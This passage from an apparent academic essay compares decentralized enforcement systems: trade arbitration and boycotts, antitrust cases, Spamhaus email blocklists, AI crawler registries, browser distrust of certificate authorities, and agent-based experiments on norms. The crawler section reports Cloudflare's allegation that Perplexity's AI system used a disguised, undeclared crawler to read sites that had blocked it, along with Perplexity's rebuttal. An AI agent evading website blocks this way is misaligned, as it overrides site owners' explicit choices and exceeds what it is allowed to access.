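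Strict rulings can make it easier for traders to be lenient. Suppose a merchant twice lets a mill pay late. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, a court may treat this as evidence of what the contract permits, and the merchant may have trouble objecting the third time. The cotton arbitrators stick to the written terms, so a favor does not weaken the merchant's rights. Traders settle many breaches themselves. Some refuse to deal with the offender for a while or spread a little gossip, then resume business.

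The International Cotton Association in Liverpool publishes a list of firms that have not paid arbitration awards and forbids its members to trade with them. The ban addresses the free-rider problem in a market with many buyers. But it also means that members no longer decide separately whether to boycott, and an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone can violate antitrust law.

### A guild against copied dresses

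American dress designers in the 1930s had little legal protection against competitors who copied a new dress and sold it for less. Manufacturers of women's clothes and fabrics therefore formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America. They registered their designs with the Guild, which sent investigators into shops to look for copies and set up tribunals to decide disputed cases. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, many because Guild members would otherwise have refused to supply them. The Guild sent its members cards naming uncooperative shops, audited their books and fined those who sold to a listed shop. By 1936 its members were selling more than 60 percent of women's garments priced at $10.75 or more wholesale.

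The Guild worked well as a classification institution. Manufacturers and retailers could find out which designs it protected, and one recognized body settled doubtful cases. But in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the US Supreme Court unanimously held the scheme unlawful. It objected that the Guild acted as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules, tribunals and punishments. The Guild argued that copying was a wrong in itself. The Court answered that even if copying were unlawful in every state, the manufacturers could not combine to suppress it by boycott.

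Boycotts can enforce a cartel's prices in the same way as they enforce honest dealing. A shop might sell dresses below an agreed price if it risked losing one supplier, but not if it risked losing two. Similarly, the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model stops cheating only if both buyers would stay away. The threat to the shop, however, raises the prices its customers pay.

Hadfield and Weingast's legal attributes do not rule this out, since a ban on discounts can be as general, clear and stable as a ban on fraud. Women who wanted cheaper dresses were in the same position as the peasant C, because the manufacturers did not need their help to enforce the rules and could ignore their interests.

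The diamond trade shows how close the two uses can be. Around 1990 the De Beers cartel controlled at least 80 percent of the world's rough diamonds, which it sold in boxes at fixed prices to selected dealers. According to Bernstein, it gave better stones to dealers who followed its rules and stopped inviting those who turned down a box. The Diamond Dealers Club faced an antitrust suit in 1951 for refusing to deal with Germans after the Second World War, and the club then added a warning against restraint of trade to its bylaws.

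### What associations may do

American antitrust law mostly targets agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but a firm acting alone can generally refuse to deal with whomever it likes. Competitors who respond the same way to the same public information have not necessarily made an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel conduct alone is not enough to establish one. The legal distinction is therefore roughly the same as the one in the definition of decentralized enforcement. Buyers who each decide alone after a public verdict are probably acting legally, while the Guild's contracts and fines plainly amounted to an agreement.

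In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter proposing restrictions on other cinemas, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors adopted the main restrictions, and the Court inferred an agreement among them because each knew that the plan depended on the others. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model also boycott only because they expect others to join, so if a classifier openly called for a boycott, a court could similarly infer an agreement among them.

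Associations have more freedom to share information than to organize boycotts. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed cement makers to tell one another about customers' unpaid bills and about contractors who ordered more cement than they were entitled to. The companies had not agreed on what to do with this information. Associations can usually also test products and publish the results. But in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Court let a manufacturer sue after a gas association refused to approve its burner and the association's member utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for it.

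Courts used to condemn most joint refusals to deal without considering the reasons for them. The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), in which a purchasing cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. It said that courts should weigh the benefits of such an exclusion against the harm, unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need.

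A boycott deters people best when its members control something the target can't get elsewhere, but that is also when it is most likely to be illegal. Bloumeroot had other ways to make a living, so he got rich despite the Hanseatic boycott, and a modern court might well have tolerated the boycott for the same reason. A strict court could condemn a system like the diamond dealers' even if all the system did was keep them honest. The dealers' best defense would be that each member agreed to arbitration in advance and faced exclusion only for refusing to pay. By contrast, many of the retailers in the Guild's scheme signed up only under threat, and companies that have sued email blocklist operators had usually not agreed to any rules.

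## Shared blocklists for email and automated traffic

An email blocklist is a list of internet addresses that its operator considers sources of spam or other abuse. The first began in 1997 as a personal list kept by two well-known software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, of addresses that had sent them spam or done other things they objected to. Other network managers soon wanted to use it. Hadfield and Weingast argued that one party's private judgment cannot serve as a common logic because nobody else can reproduce it. Rand and Vixie's list spread anyway, because a mail server can check almost instantly whether an address is listed, and nobody has to work out why it was listed.

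### How a mail server checks a sender

The lookup uses the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers normally use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, describes how it works:

1. A computer with the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server to deliver a message.
2. The mail server reverses the four numbers to get 99.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result in the DNS.
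3. If the address is on the list, the answer is usually 127.0.0.2, which is just a code for "listed". If it isn't, the DNS has no entry.
4. The server can also request a short text giving the reason for the listing.
5. The server then follows the settings its own administrator has chosen. It may refuse the message, or it may count the listing as one factor in a spam score.

The mail server, not the list's operator, refuses the message. In *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, Lewis and Sergeant (2012) point out that a list blocks nothing if nobody uses it, and they hold administrators responsible for whatever their servers refuse. A server that refuses a message often returns the reason to the sender. In 2018 the email blog Word to the Wise published a rejection from a Microsoft server that named Spamhaus, the list's operator, and linked to a page for requesting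 removal.

These lookups use few resources, but they raise the privacy problem that Hadfield and Weingast saw in relying on an oracle. A server usually sends a query for every incoming message, so the blocklist's operator can estimate how much mail a particular address sends.

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers decide whether to boycott after each verdict, whereas a mail administrator decides once, when setting up the server, and the server then applies every later verdict automatically. This gives list operators more influence than their lack of formal power suggests. Some operators have shut down a list by adding every internet address to it, to force administrators to stop using it. Servers that still consulted the list could then reject all incoming mail. In 2026 Spamhaus warned users of its free lists on Oracle's network that they risked losing some or all of their email after April 15 unless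 they changed their settings.

### Why receivers use a list

A mail server benefits immediately from refusing spam, whereas the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model give up a good purchase when they boycott. Suppose a server receives 80,000 spam messages and 20,000 real ones a day, and a blocklist blocks 90 percent of the spam and one in a thousand real messages. The list then blocks 72,000 spam messages and 20 real ones a day. Using it is worthwhile as long as losing a real message is less than 3,600 times as bad as receiving a spam message, whatever other administrators do.

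Deterring spammers still requires many receivers to block them. Spammers hardly notice if one company refuses their mail, but they may lose most of their audience if thousands do. Each company uses the shared blocklist to protect itself, so deterrence is a by-product, and nobody has to punish companies that don't use it.

A mail administrator has less incentive to use a blocklist that includes addresses that have not sent spam. Suppose a hosting company has 256 addresses and spammers use six of them. Blocking the other 250 stops no more spam for now and may block legitimate mail. It can still make sense if the spammers are likely to move to neighboring addresses. Otherwise, it helps only if the hosting company has so much outgoing mail blocked that it expels the spammers, which requires many receivers to block the whole range. The administrator then faces nearly the same problem as Hadfield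 and Weingast's buyers.

### How Spamhaus lists and removes addresses

Spamhaus, a nonprofit that investigates spam and online crime, runs some of the most widely used lists. By its own count in *Strengthening trust and safety across the internet*, its data protected 4.5 billion mailboxes in November 2026, though many people have more than one.

Spamhaus's main list has 30,000 to 40,000 entries, each covering a single address or a range. Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, and its investigators do not consider a message's legality or content. This makes the rule fairly predictable, because a company usually knows whether its recipients asked for its mail. But the list also covers addresses that merely "appear to Spamhaus" to be available for abuse, which leaves more to the investigators' judgment.

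Spamhaus notifies the network responsible for a listed address, and only that network can request the address's removal. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, a business that has fixed the problem must explain the fix to its internet provider, which then decides whether to send the request. Removal is free, and Spamhaus alone makes the final decision. The list updates every five minutes. A separate list covers addresses that should not normally send mail directly, such as home connections. An administrator with a legitimate mail server can remove its address from that list in about 15 minutes.

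Spamhaus Technology, the company that distributes the data, has no control over what goes on the lists. This separation should make it harder for a paying customer to influence what gets listed, though outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

If a network keeps ignoring complaints, Spamhaus may list its other addresses or the entire network. In a presentation, Spamhaus (2024) called this a rare last resort for networks that don't respond, refuse to act or lie about having fixed a problem. The wardens of the Champagne fairs applied similar pressure by threatening to ban all of London's merchants over one man's debt. Both measures penalize innocent members of a group to push someone with power over the offender to act.

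In a 2013 mailing-list discussion about a complaint from Latvia's computer security team, one participant accused Spamhaus of having also bullied Austria's domain registry and disregarded local law. Håkanson (2013) replied that Spamhaus only runs a list, which other people choose to apply on their own servers. This is true, but a listed registry can still have much of its email blocked if most of its recipients use the list.

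### Errors, shared addresses and disagreement

Spamhaus says its rate of false positives (legitimate senders listed by mistake) is extremely low, but gives no figure with the claim. An error rate is hard to measure because only the recipient knows whether a message was welcome. The result also depends on whose mail is tested, so Lewis and Sergeant advise administrators to test a list on their own mail.

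Independent studies give a rough idea of how much spam the lists catch and whom they harm. Ramachandran and Feamster found in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006) that nearly 80 percent of the spam they collected came from computers on at least one of eight blocklists. Spammers have changed their methods since then, so the figure is weak evidence of how much current lists catch.

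Blocklists harm innocent people mostly because internet providers often put many customers behind one address or give a customer's old address to someone else. One infected computer can therefore get other customers blocked. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan et al., 2020) examined 151 public blocklists of various kinds and found that more than half contained at least one shared or reassigned address. A listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users, for as long as 44 days. The study used the file-sharing network BitTorrent to find people who shared an address, so it probably missed many others.

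Blocklists also differ in which addresses they include. By 2012 there were more than 700 public lists, with different purposes and standards. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared 47 lists of suspicious addresses and found little overlap, even among lists that covered the same kind of threat. A boycott by Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers would fail if they relied on lists that differed this much, but a mail server benefits from a good list even if nobody else uses it. The differences are harder on senders, who may have to satisfy several operators with different rules. A listing on an obscure list, however, may have so little effect that the sender ignores it.

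### What operators expect of each other

The guidance that Lewis and Sergeant wrote for list operators represents the consensus of an internet research group. It includes several of Fuller's requirements for law:

- Operators should publish clear criteria for listing and removal, and must follow them.
- They should keep a record of the reasons for each listing.
- Listings should normally expire unless the problem continues.
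- Operators should answer removal requests within two days and must answer within seven, unless they have already told the person that further discussion is pointless.
- They must not charge for removal, because this looks like extortion.
- Before closing a list, they must warn its users, preferably at least a month ahead.

Lewis and Sergeant's guidance places no limits on the criteria for listing. An operator may even list people for insulting him, provided he announces it. The guidance leaves it to administrators to avoid lists whose rules they dislike. This protects administrators better than senders, who cannot choose which lists their recipients use.

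Operators also do not have to reveal exactly how they detect spam. Many use spam traps, email addresses that no real person uses, so any mail sent to them is suspicious. A spammer who knew the addresses would avoid them, so the fully public reasoning that Hadfield and Weingast favor would help spammers escape detection. Publishing the rule while keeping the traps secret is a reasonable compromise, though the secrecy makes a mistaken listing harder to challenge.

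Lewis and Sergeant advise most operators against restricting who may request removal, but Spamhaus accepts requests for its main list only from the network owner. This restriction gives providers a reason to deal with spammers among their customers. It also means that a wrongly listed business needs its provider's help to be removed.

### A lawsuit and an attack

In 2006 e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. It alleged that Spamhaus had defamed it, interfered with its business, and coerced its business partners into refusing to deal with it. Spamhaus first defended the case and then withdrew, arguing that the American court had no authority over it. The court entered a default judgment for $11.7 million, so e360 won without having to prove that the listing was wrong. Osborne Clarke's *Spamhaus blacklisting unleashes US whirlwind* reports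 that the court also ordered Spamhaus not to cause any of e360's email to be blocked or delayed.

Spamhaus did not comply. Its chief executive, Steve Linford, said in a statement printed in Pinsent Masons' *Spamhaus rejects 11 million US judgment* that e360's owner could send as much email as he liked, "just not to Spamhaus users." e360 asked the judge to hold Spamhaus in contempt, and he declined in October 2006. An appeals court upheld the default judgment the next year but threw out the damages and the order, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

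e360 then raised its claim to $135 million. After a trial on damages alone, the judge awarded $27,002. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, cut this to three dollars, because e360 had calculated its lost revenue and not its lost profit. He also observed that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email." It had published its list free of charge without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's messages had failed to arrive.

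The default judgment had already made Spamhaus liable, so the courts never decided whether an operator that only publishes a list should be liable for what others do with it. The remark about blocking concerned only what evidence Spamhaus had to hand over, although supporters of blocklists sometimes treat the case as a vindication.

Another blocklisted company's dispute with Spamhaus ended in an attack on Spamhaus. Spamhaus had complained about Cyberbunker, a Dutch hosting company, to the providers that connected it to the internet. According to Spamhaus, the providers cut Cyberbunker off one by one, and Krebs on Security (2013) reports that the attack began hours after the last provider did so. In this case, Spamhaus had asked particular companies to act as well as publishing a list.

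The attackers flooded Spamhaus with traffic. Spamhaus hired Cloudflare for protection, and Cloudflare at first measured about 10 billion bits per second, according to *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* by its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2013). The traffic later passed 300 billion bits per second and, according to Krebs on Security (2016), briefly knocked Cloudflare itself offline. A Dutch court convicted Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who denied involvement, and sentenced him to 240 days in jail. DutchNews' *Dutch hacker found guilty of 2013 cyber attack but won't be jailed* (2016) reports that 185 of those days were suspended and that he had already served the rest.

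Nobody could have attacked every mail server that used the list, but those servers all depended on one organization to decide which senders to list. Spamhaus now uses more than 80 servers around the world to answer queries. Organizations that use a blocklist heavily usually keep their own copy, which protects them for a while if the operator goes offline.

### Crawlers and AI agents

Websites face a similar problem with crawlers, programs that collect their pages automatically. A site can list the pages crawlers should not visit in a file called robots.txt, but following it is voluntary. Many sites therefore rely on companies such as Cloudflare to filter their traffic. Cloudflare keeps a registry of verified bots, whose operators must identify themselves honestly, give each bot a clear purpose, limit their traffic and respect robots.txt.

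In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, a company whose AI system answers questions using web pages, from this registry. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that customers found Perplexity could still read their pages after they blocked its declared crawlers. They set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them and asked Perplexity about them, and it answered in detail. They reported that when a site blocked the declared crawler, another visited disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. They attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million to the disguised one. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped when told to.

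Perplexity replied that Cloudflare could not tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* also reports Perplexity's claim that up to 6 million of the daily requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, which provides web browsers for AI agents. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at under 45,000 requests a day.

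If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale of the evasion. But this would not explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. Perplexity's better argument is that an assistant fetching a page because a user just asked about it differs from a crawler copying the web in bulk. The visits in Cloudflare's test were user requests of this sort, since the researchers prompted each one with a question.

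Cloudflare received the complaints, investigated them, reached a verdict and added rules to block the disguised crawler. No independent body reviewed the dispute, and Cloudflare also sells protection against bots. Site owners can still choose which declared crawlers to admit, but classification and enforcement are much less separate here than at Spamhaus.

### Agents acting for a user

Some agents now sign their requests using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. ChatGPT Agent was doing so by 2025. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so a website can check who sent it. The website can then block one operator without blocking others who share its internet address. However, a signature does not show that an agent behaves well, and a blocked operator may return with a new key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and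 colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes ways to link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a license plate links a car to its owner. The link could stay private unless, for example, a court needed it.

Signing helps only if websites admit some of the agents that sign. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, complain that platforms and security companies have almost unlimited discretion to block agents and often block them in secret. A rejected email usually comes back with a reason, but a user whose agent gets a degraded page may never find out why. American law currently gives such users little help. According to Pattison and colleagues, a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity points toward a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user.

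Pattison and colleagues propose that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Agents would disclose whom they act for and why, platforms would disclose how they treat agents, and any restriction would have to address a concrete harm in the least restrictive way. One difficulty is that an agent might open five hundred pages to compare hotel prices when a person might open five. Websites also lose advertising income when agents read their pages for people. Pattison and colleagues argue from the consumer's side and don't claim to weigh every interest.

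The conflict is harder to settle than the one over spam. A mail administrator and the server's users mostly want to block the same messages, but a website owner may want to block an agent sent by its own paying customer. The registry depends on website owners to use its classifications and does not need those customers' help, so Hadfield and Weingast's model predicts that the registry will favor the owners.

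Blocking every agent that identifies itself also gives agents a reason to disguise themselves, and it mostly stops the honest ones. Many newer agents work inside a browser where the user has already logged in, and a website has trouble telling them from the user.

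## Web certificates: revoking trust through browsers

A website that checks an AI agent's signature still has to find out whose key made it. Browsers have had the same problem with websites since the 1990s. When someone types a bank's address, the computer that answers could belong to an impostor on the same wireless network. The server therefore sends a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls that address. For an "extended validation" certificate, the authority also checks the organization's legal identity. The authority does not vouch for anyone's honesty in either case, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate.

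The browser checks that the certificate matches the site's address, that it has not expired and that the server holds the certificate's secret key. It then follows a chain of signatures. Authorities usually sign websites' certificates with an intermediate key, which they have certified with a root key. The browser accepts the chain only if it ends at a root in its root store, a list of roots that the maker of the browser or operating system has approved. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), validity also depends on whether the authority has revoked the certificate and on any further browser policies.

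Classification therefore happens at two levels. An authority can revoke a single certificate, for example because someone has stolen its key. A browser maker can stop trusting an authority, which affects all the websites that buy certificates from it.

### Verdicts that browsers ignored

Like an entry on an email blocklist, a revocation has no effect unless other people's software acts on it. Certificate authorities first published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. They later added an online service (OCSP) that let browsers check one certificate at a time.

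Browsers that got no answer to a revocation check usually let the connection proceed. *F-PKI* (2021) quotes the engineer Adam Langley, who compared this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who can impersonate a bank on a wireless network can usually block the check too, so it failed when it was most needed. Requiring an answer would have made users safer, but it would also have made many working websites fail, because an authority's server might be down and public Wi-Fi often blocks outside connections until the user logs in. Users would have noticed these failures far more often than the attacks.

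Some browsers never checked whether a certificate had been revoked. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites an older scan which found that certificate authorities had revoked 8 percent of the certificates websites were using. Google's revocation list for Chrome covered only 0.35 percent of all revocations. A later study put the revocation rate at 1.29 percent when there had been no mass revocation.

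Online checks also revealed to the authority which websites people were visiting, much as a blocklist operator can see who is sending mail. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, shut down its online checking service on August 6, 2025, mainly for this reason. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google's certificate authority scheduled its own service to end on May 1, 2026, according to Google's *October 2025* (2025).

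### Pushed lists and shorter lifetimes

Browser makers now collect revocations and send them to browsers in advance, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking a browser's query about a certificate's status. Chrome receives a selection of revocations, while Firefox uses CRLite, which compresses a much fuller list. The compression can make a good certificate appear revoked, but Mozilla, Firefox's maker, can find and correct these errors beforehand by checking the list against public logs of existing certificates.

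The other remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates from 398 days to 47. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favor, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers that voted in favor. The limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to SSLInsights' *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap*.

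If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, a 398-day certificate has an average of 199 days left, and a 47-day certificate has about 24. Browsers can enforce an expiry date without asking anyone, so the thief can't use the certificate after that date even if nobody notices the theft. Shorter lifetimes require website owners to automate renewal. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote on shorter lifetimes, thought the final reduction to 47 days too drastic and warned that some sites might give up encryption.

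### Entrust

On March 4, 2024, Ryan Dickson of Google told the certificate authority Entrust that some of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to a document describing its practices. Two days later, Entrust (2024) posted an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where authorities report their own mistakes and anyone can question them. Authorities report even trivial mistakes. For example, Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) announces an incident report about a missed deadline for adding a statement to a policy document.

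The missing link was of little use to anyone. The Forum's general rules advised against including it, but its rules for extended validation required it, so Entrust could have included it without breaking either. Instead, Entrust kept issuing certificates without the link and refused to revoke the 24,819 it had already found. It argued that replacing them would burden banks and governments without making anyone safer, and proposed changing the rule.

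Commenters objected that certificate authorities could not suspend rules they disliked. One wrote that other authorities had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days. Another asked whether Entrust could replace all 24,000 certificates within 24 hours if someone had compromised their keys. Even if the rule was useless, Entrust's response to breaking it was evidence of how it would act in a real emergency.

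Entrust gave in after Mozilla asked it to stop issuing the faulty certificates and to explain the delay in revoking them. The industry's deadline for revoking them was five days. By May 1, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust had revoked 14,736 certificates, or 55 percent of a total that had grown to 26,668.

Mozilla then demanded a full report by June 7. In its request, Mozilla (2024) said that the incidents were relatively minor at first but that Entrust's poor response had made them substantially worse. Entrust had handled similar incidents badly in 2020 and had promised never again to decide against revoking certificates. Critics of the June report pointed out that it repeated several of the 2020 promises.

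Google announced its decision on June 27, while Mozilla was still reviewing the report. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) bases the decision on six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after October 31, a date Google later moved to November 11. Certificates issued earlier would work until they expired, and websites had more than four months to find another supplier. Companies could also override the decision on their own computers.

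*Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) set a cut-off of November 30. Apple chose November 15, and the makers of Java adopted Google's date. Microsoft did not announce its decision until February 2025 and chose April 16. By then Entrust had already stopped issuing website certificates; *Announcement* (France, 2025) says that it shut down its issuing systems in mid-March. Entrust had passed its customers to a competitor, Sectigo, which took over many of Entrust's keys that September.

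The differing dates suggest that the browser makers decided separately. But the other browser makers' decisions mattered less after Google's, because any business that wanted Chrome users to visit its site had to leave Entrust anyway.

### What public logs reveal

Commenters could check much of what Entrust told them because authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. The authority attaches these timestamps to the certificate, and Chrome rejects certificates without them. Each log also publishes a cryptographic summary of its contents, so outsiders can detect later changes or deletions.

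A bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. In the Entrust case, one commenter linked to a new certificate to show that Entrust was still making the same mistake. Another searched the logs and listed customers who would need replacement certificates, including JPMorgan Chase and Delta Air Lines.

Google also used the log timestamps to enforce its cut-off, since an authority cannot backdate a timestamp that someone else has signed. Firefox instead relied on the date that the authority wrote in the certificate. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, pointed out that Entrust could falsify this date and that Firefox did not then require logging that might expose the fraud. He concluded that Mozilla's cut-off could retire an authority gradually but gave almost no protection against a dishonest one.

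Ayer also found that copying a verdict can change its effect. Many programs besides Firefox use Mozilla's root list, but the usual file format cannot record a cut-off date. Most of the prominent programs he surveyed would therefore keep accepting new Entrust certificates. Others would reject all Entrust certificates, including those Mozilla had said should keep working.

### Other removals

Browser makers act faster when people are in danger. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google and other sites, one of which was used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and the company went bankrupt within a month. Symantec had issued certificates improperly, but it was one of the largest authorities, and banning it immediately would have broken much of the web, so Google phased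 it out over more than a year, finishing in 2018. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls this the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem.

In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary after July 31. Apple's *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates* shows that by then Apple had been rejecting new NetLock certificates for more than eight months, so browser makers do not always follow one another quickly. Some removals are not punishments. In July 2026 Chrome retired three roots belonging to DigiCert, a large authority, because Google wants separate roots for website certificates.

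The most serious recent case involves eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority that had created eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the secret keys from the public certificates and then impersonate any website. On October 17, 2026, a researcher named Wayne proved this to the browser makers by using each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", and anyone could verify the signatures with standard software. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Firefox and Chrome blocked the intermediate certificates that day, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20.

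The keys had been vulnerable since April 2025, but the public logs contained no certificates from these intermediates. Attackers therefore could not have fooled browsers that require logging. Many other programs neither require logging nor receive revocations. Apple did not fix the command-line tools on its Macs until November 9, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

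On October 22 eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business. Google still decided that Chrome would reject certificates issued under eMudhra's remaining root after November 16. Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly explained how it handled its other keys. The logs couldn't settle that question because they record certificates, not an authority's internal practices.

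### A few enforcers with a great deal of power

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which certificate authorities to trust on behalf of billions of people, few of whom know that root stores exist. Each organization decides alone, which fits the definition of decentralized enforcement, but classifying and sanctioning are hardly separate here. Google both judged Entrust and programmed Chrome to reject its certificates. Outsiders mostly gathered and debated the evidence.

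In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join. But a large browser maker can exclude a certificate authority on its own, because few websites would buy a certificate that triggers a full-page warning in Chrome, even if every other browser accepted it. In practice, the strictest large browser maker sets the rule. For example, certificate authorities voted down a proposal in 2019 to limit certificate lifetimes to about 13 months, but Apple imposed the limit alone the next year and other browser makers followed.

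Browser makers face complaints when strict enforcement stops websites from working. After the eMudhra removals, people complained to Mozilla that Firefox could not load two Indian government sites. A cut-off date that spares existing certificates avoids most of this disruption, so browser makers can more easily punish authorities for lesser offenses as well as serious ones. It would help less against Let's Encrypt, whose certificates protect about 700 million websites, because other authorities would have to take on all those customers.

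Public argument restrains browser makers too. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says that comments from certificate authorities reshaped its plan to limit how long a root can stay in Chrome's store. But an authority that a browser stops trusting has no independent body to appeal to. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it has a commercial interest in the market it judges. Dickson reported Entrust's mistake in a personal capacity and later criticized its response on behalf of Chrome's root program. None of this shows that Google treated Entrust unfairly, and Mozilla reached a conclusion similar to Google's from the same public record.

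The grounds for removing an authority are less predictable than the rules for individual certificates. An authority has five days to revoke a certificate with a missing link. Google decides whether to keep an authority's root based on whether its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, and nobody can calculate in advance how many late revocations would lead to removal. Legislation may narrow browsers' discretion. An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognize website certificates from authorities that European governments supervise, with an exception for substantiated security concerns.

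## Experiments with artificial agents

Each time browser makers remove a certificate authority, they show that they still enforce the rules. Members of other groups may rarely see such evidence. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a seller who fears a boycott doesn't cheat, so the buyers never boycott and neither buyer can see whether the other still would. Since 2018 Hadfield and several computer scientists have used artificial agents to study how members of a group could learn who will punish, what to punish and whose classifications to follow. The first agents were simple simulations, and many of the later ones are language models.

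### Rules that benefit nobody directly

Awá men, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village.

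*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes this example from ethnographers and uses the term "silly rules" for rules that people enforce although obeying them benefits nobody else directly. Such rules can still matter to the people who follow them. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules let members learn, at little loss to themselves, whether their group enforces its rules. In their model, members meet in pairs, and an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one member, the victim, while the other is a bystander. Some members always punish violations as bystanders, and others never do. Punishers lose a small amount in every meeting by signaling that they punish, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule,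 the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. Members estimate the share of punishers from the people they have met. They can leave the group permanently and receive zero, which is better than staying if fewer than half the members are punishers.

Silly rules are wasteful when members already know how common punishers are. Suppose 60 percent of members are punishers. A member is the victim in half of the important meetings and gains 0.2 on average in those, so an important meeting is worth 0.1. If a punisher loses 0.02 per meeting by showing that they are one, doing so is worthwhile when all meetings are important. But if there are nine silly meetings for every important one, a punisher loses 0.2 to gain 0.1. In simulations with the same loss per meeting, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while groups with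 few kept their members.

The researchers then made members unsure of each other. Members still estimated that 60 percent were punishers, but with as little confidence as if they had met only two people. Meeting one bystander who does not punish lowers such an estimate to 40 percent, so a few unlucky meetings can drive people out of a sound group. With many silly rules, members meet more bystanders between important cases and can correct a mistaken estimate at little risk. When members lost little by showing their type, about 75 percent of the groups in which nine meetings in ten involved silly rules survived 250 rounds, with around 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When only 40 percent of members were really punishers, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

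This works only if, as the model assumes, people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. If villagers mock a man's feathers but ignore theft, an observer who sees the mockery may wrongly expect them to punish theft. The model also leaves out any burden on outsiders who have to obey the silly rules.

### The poisonous berry and the harmless one

Members in that model know all the rules and how to punish from the start. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents that at first knew nothing. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward.

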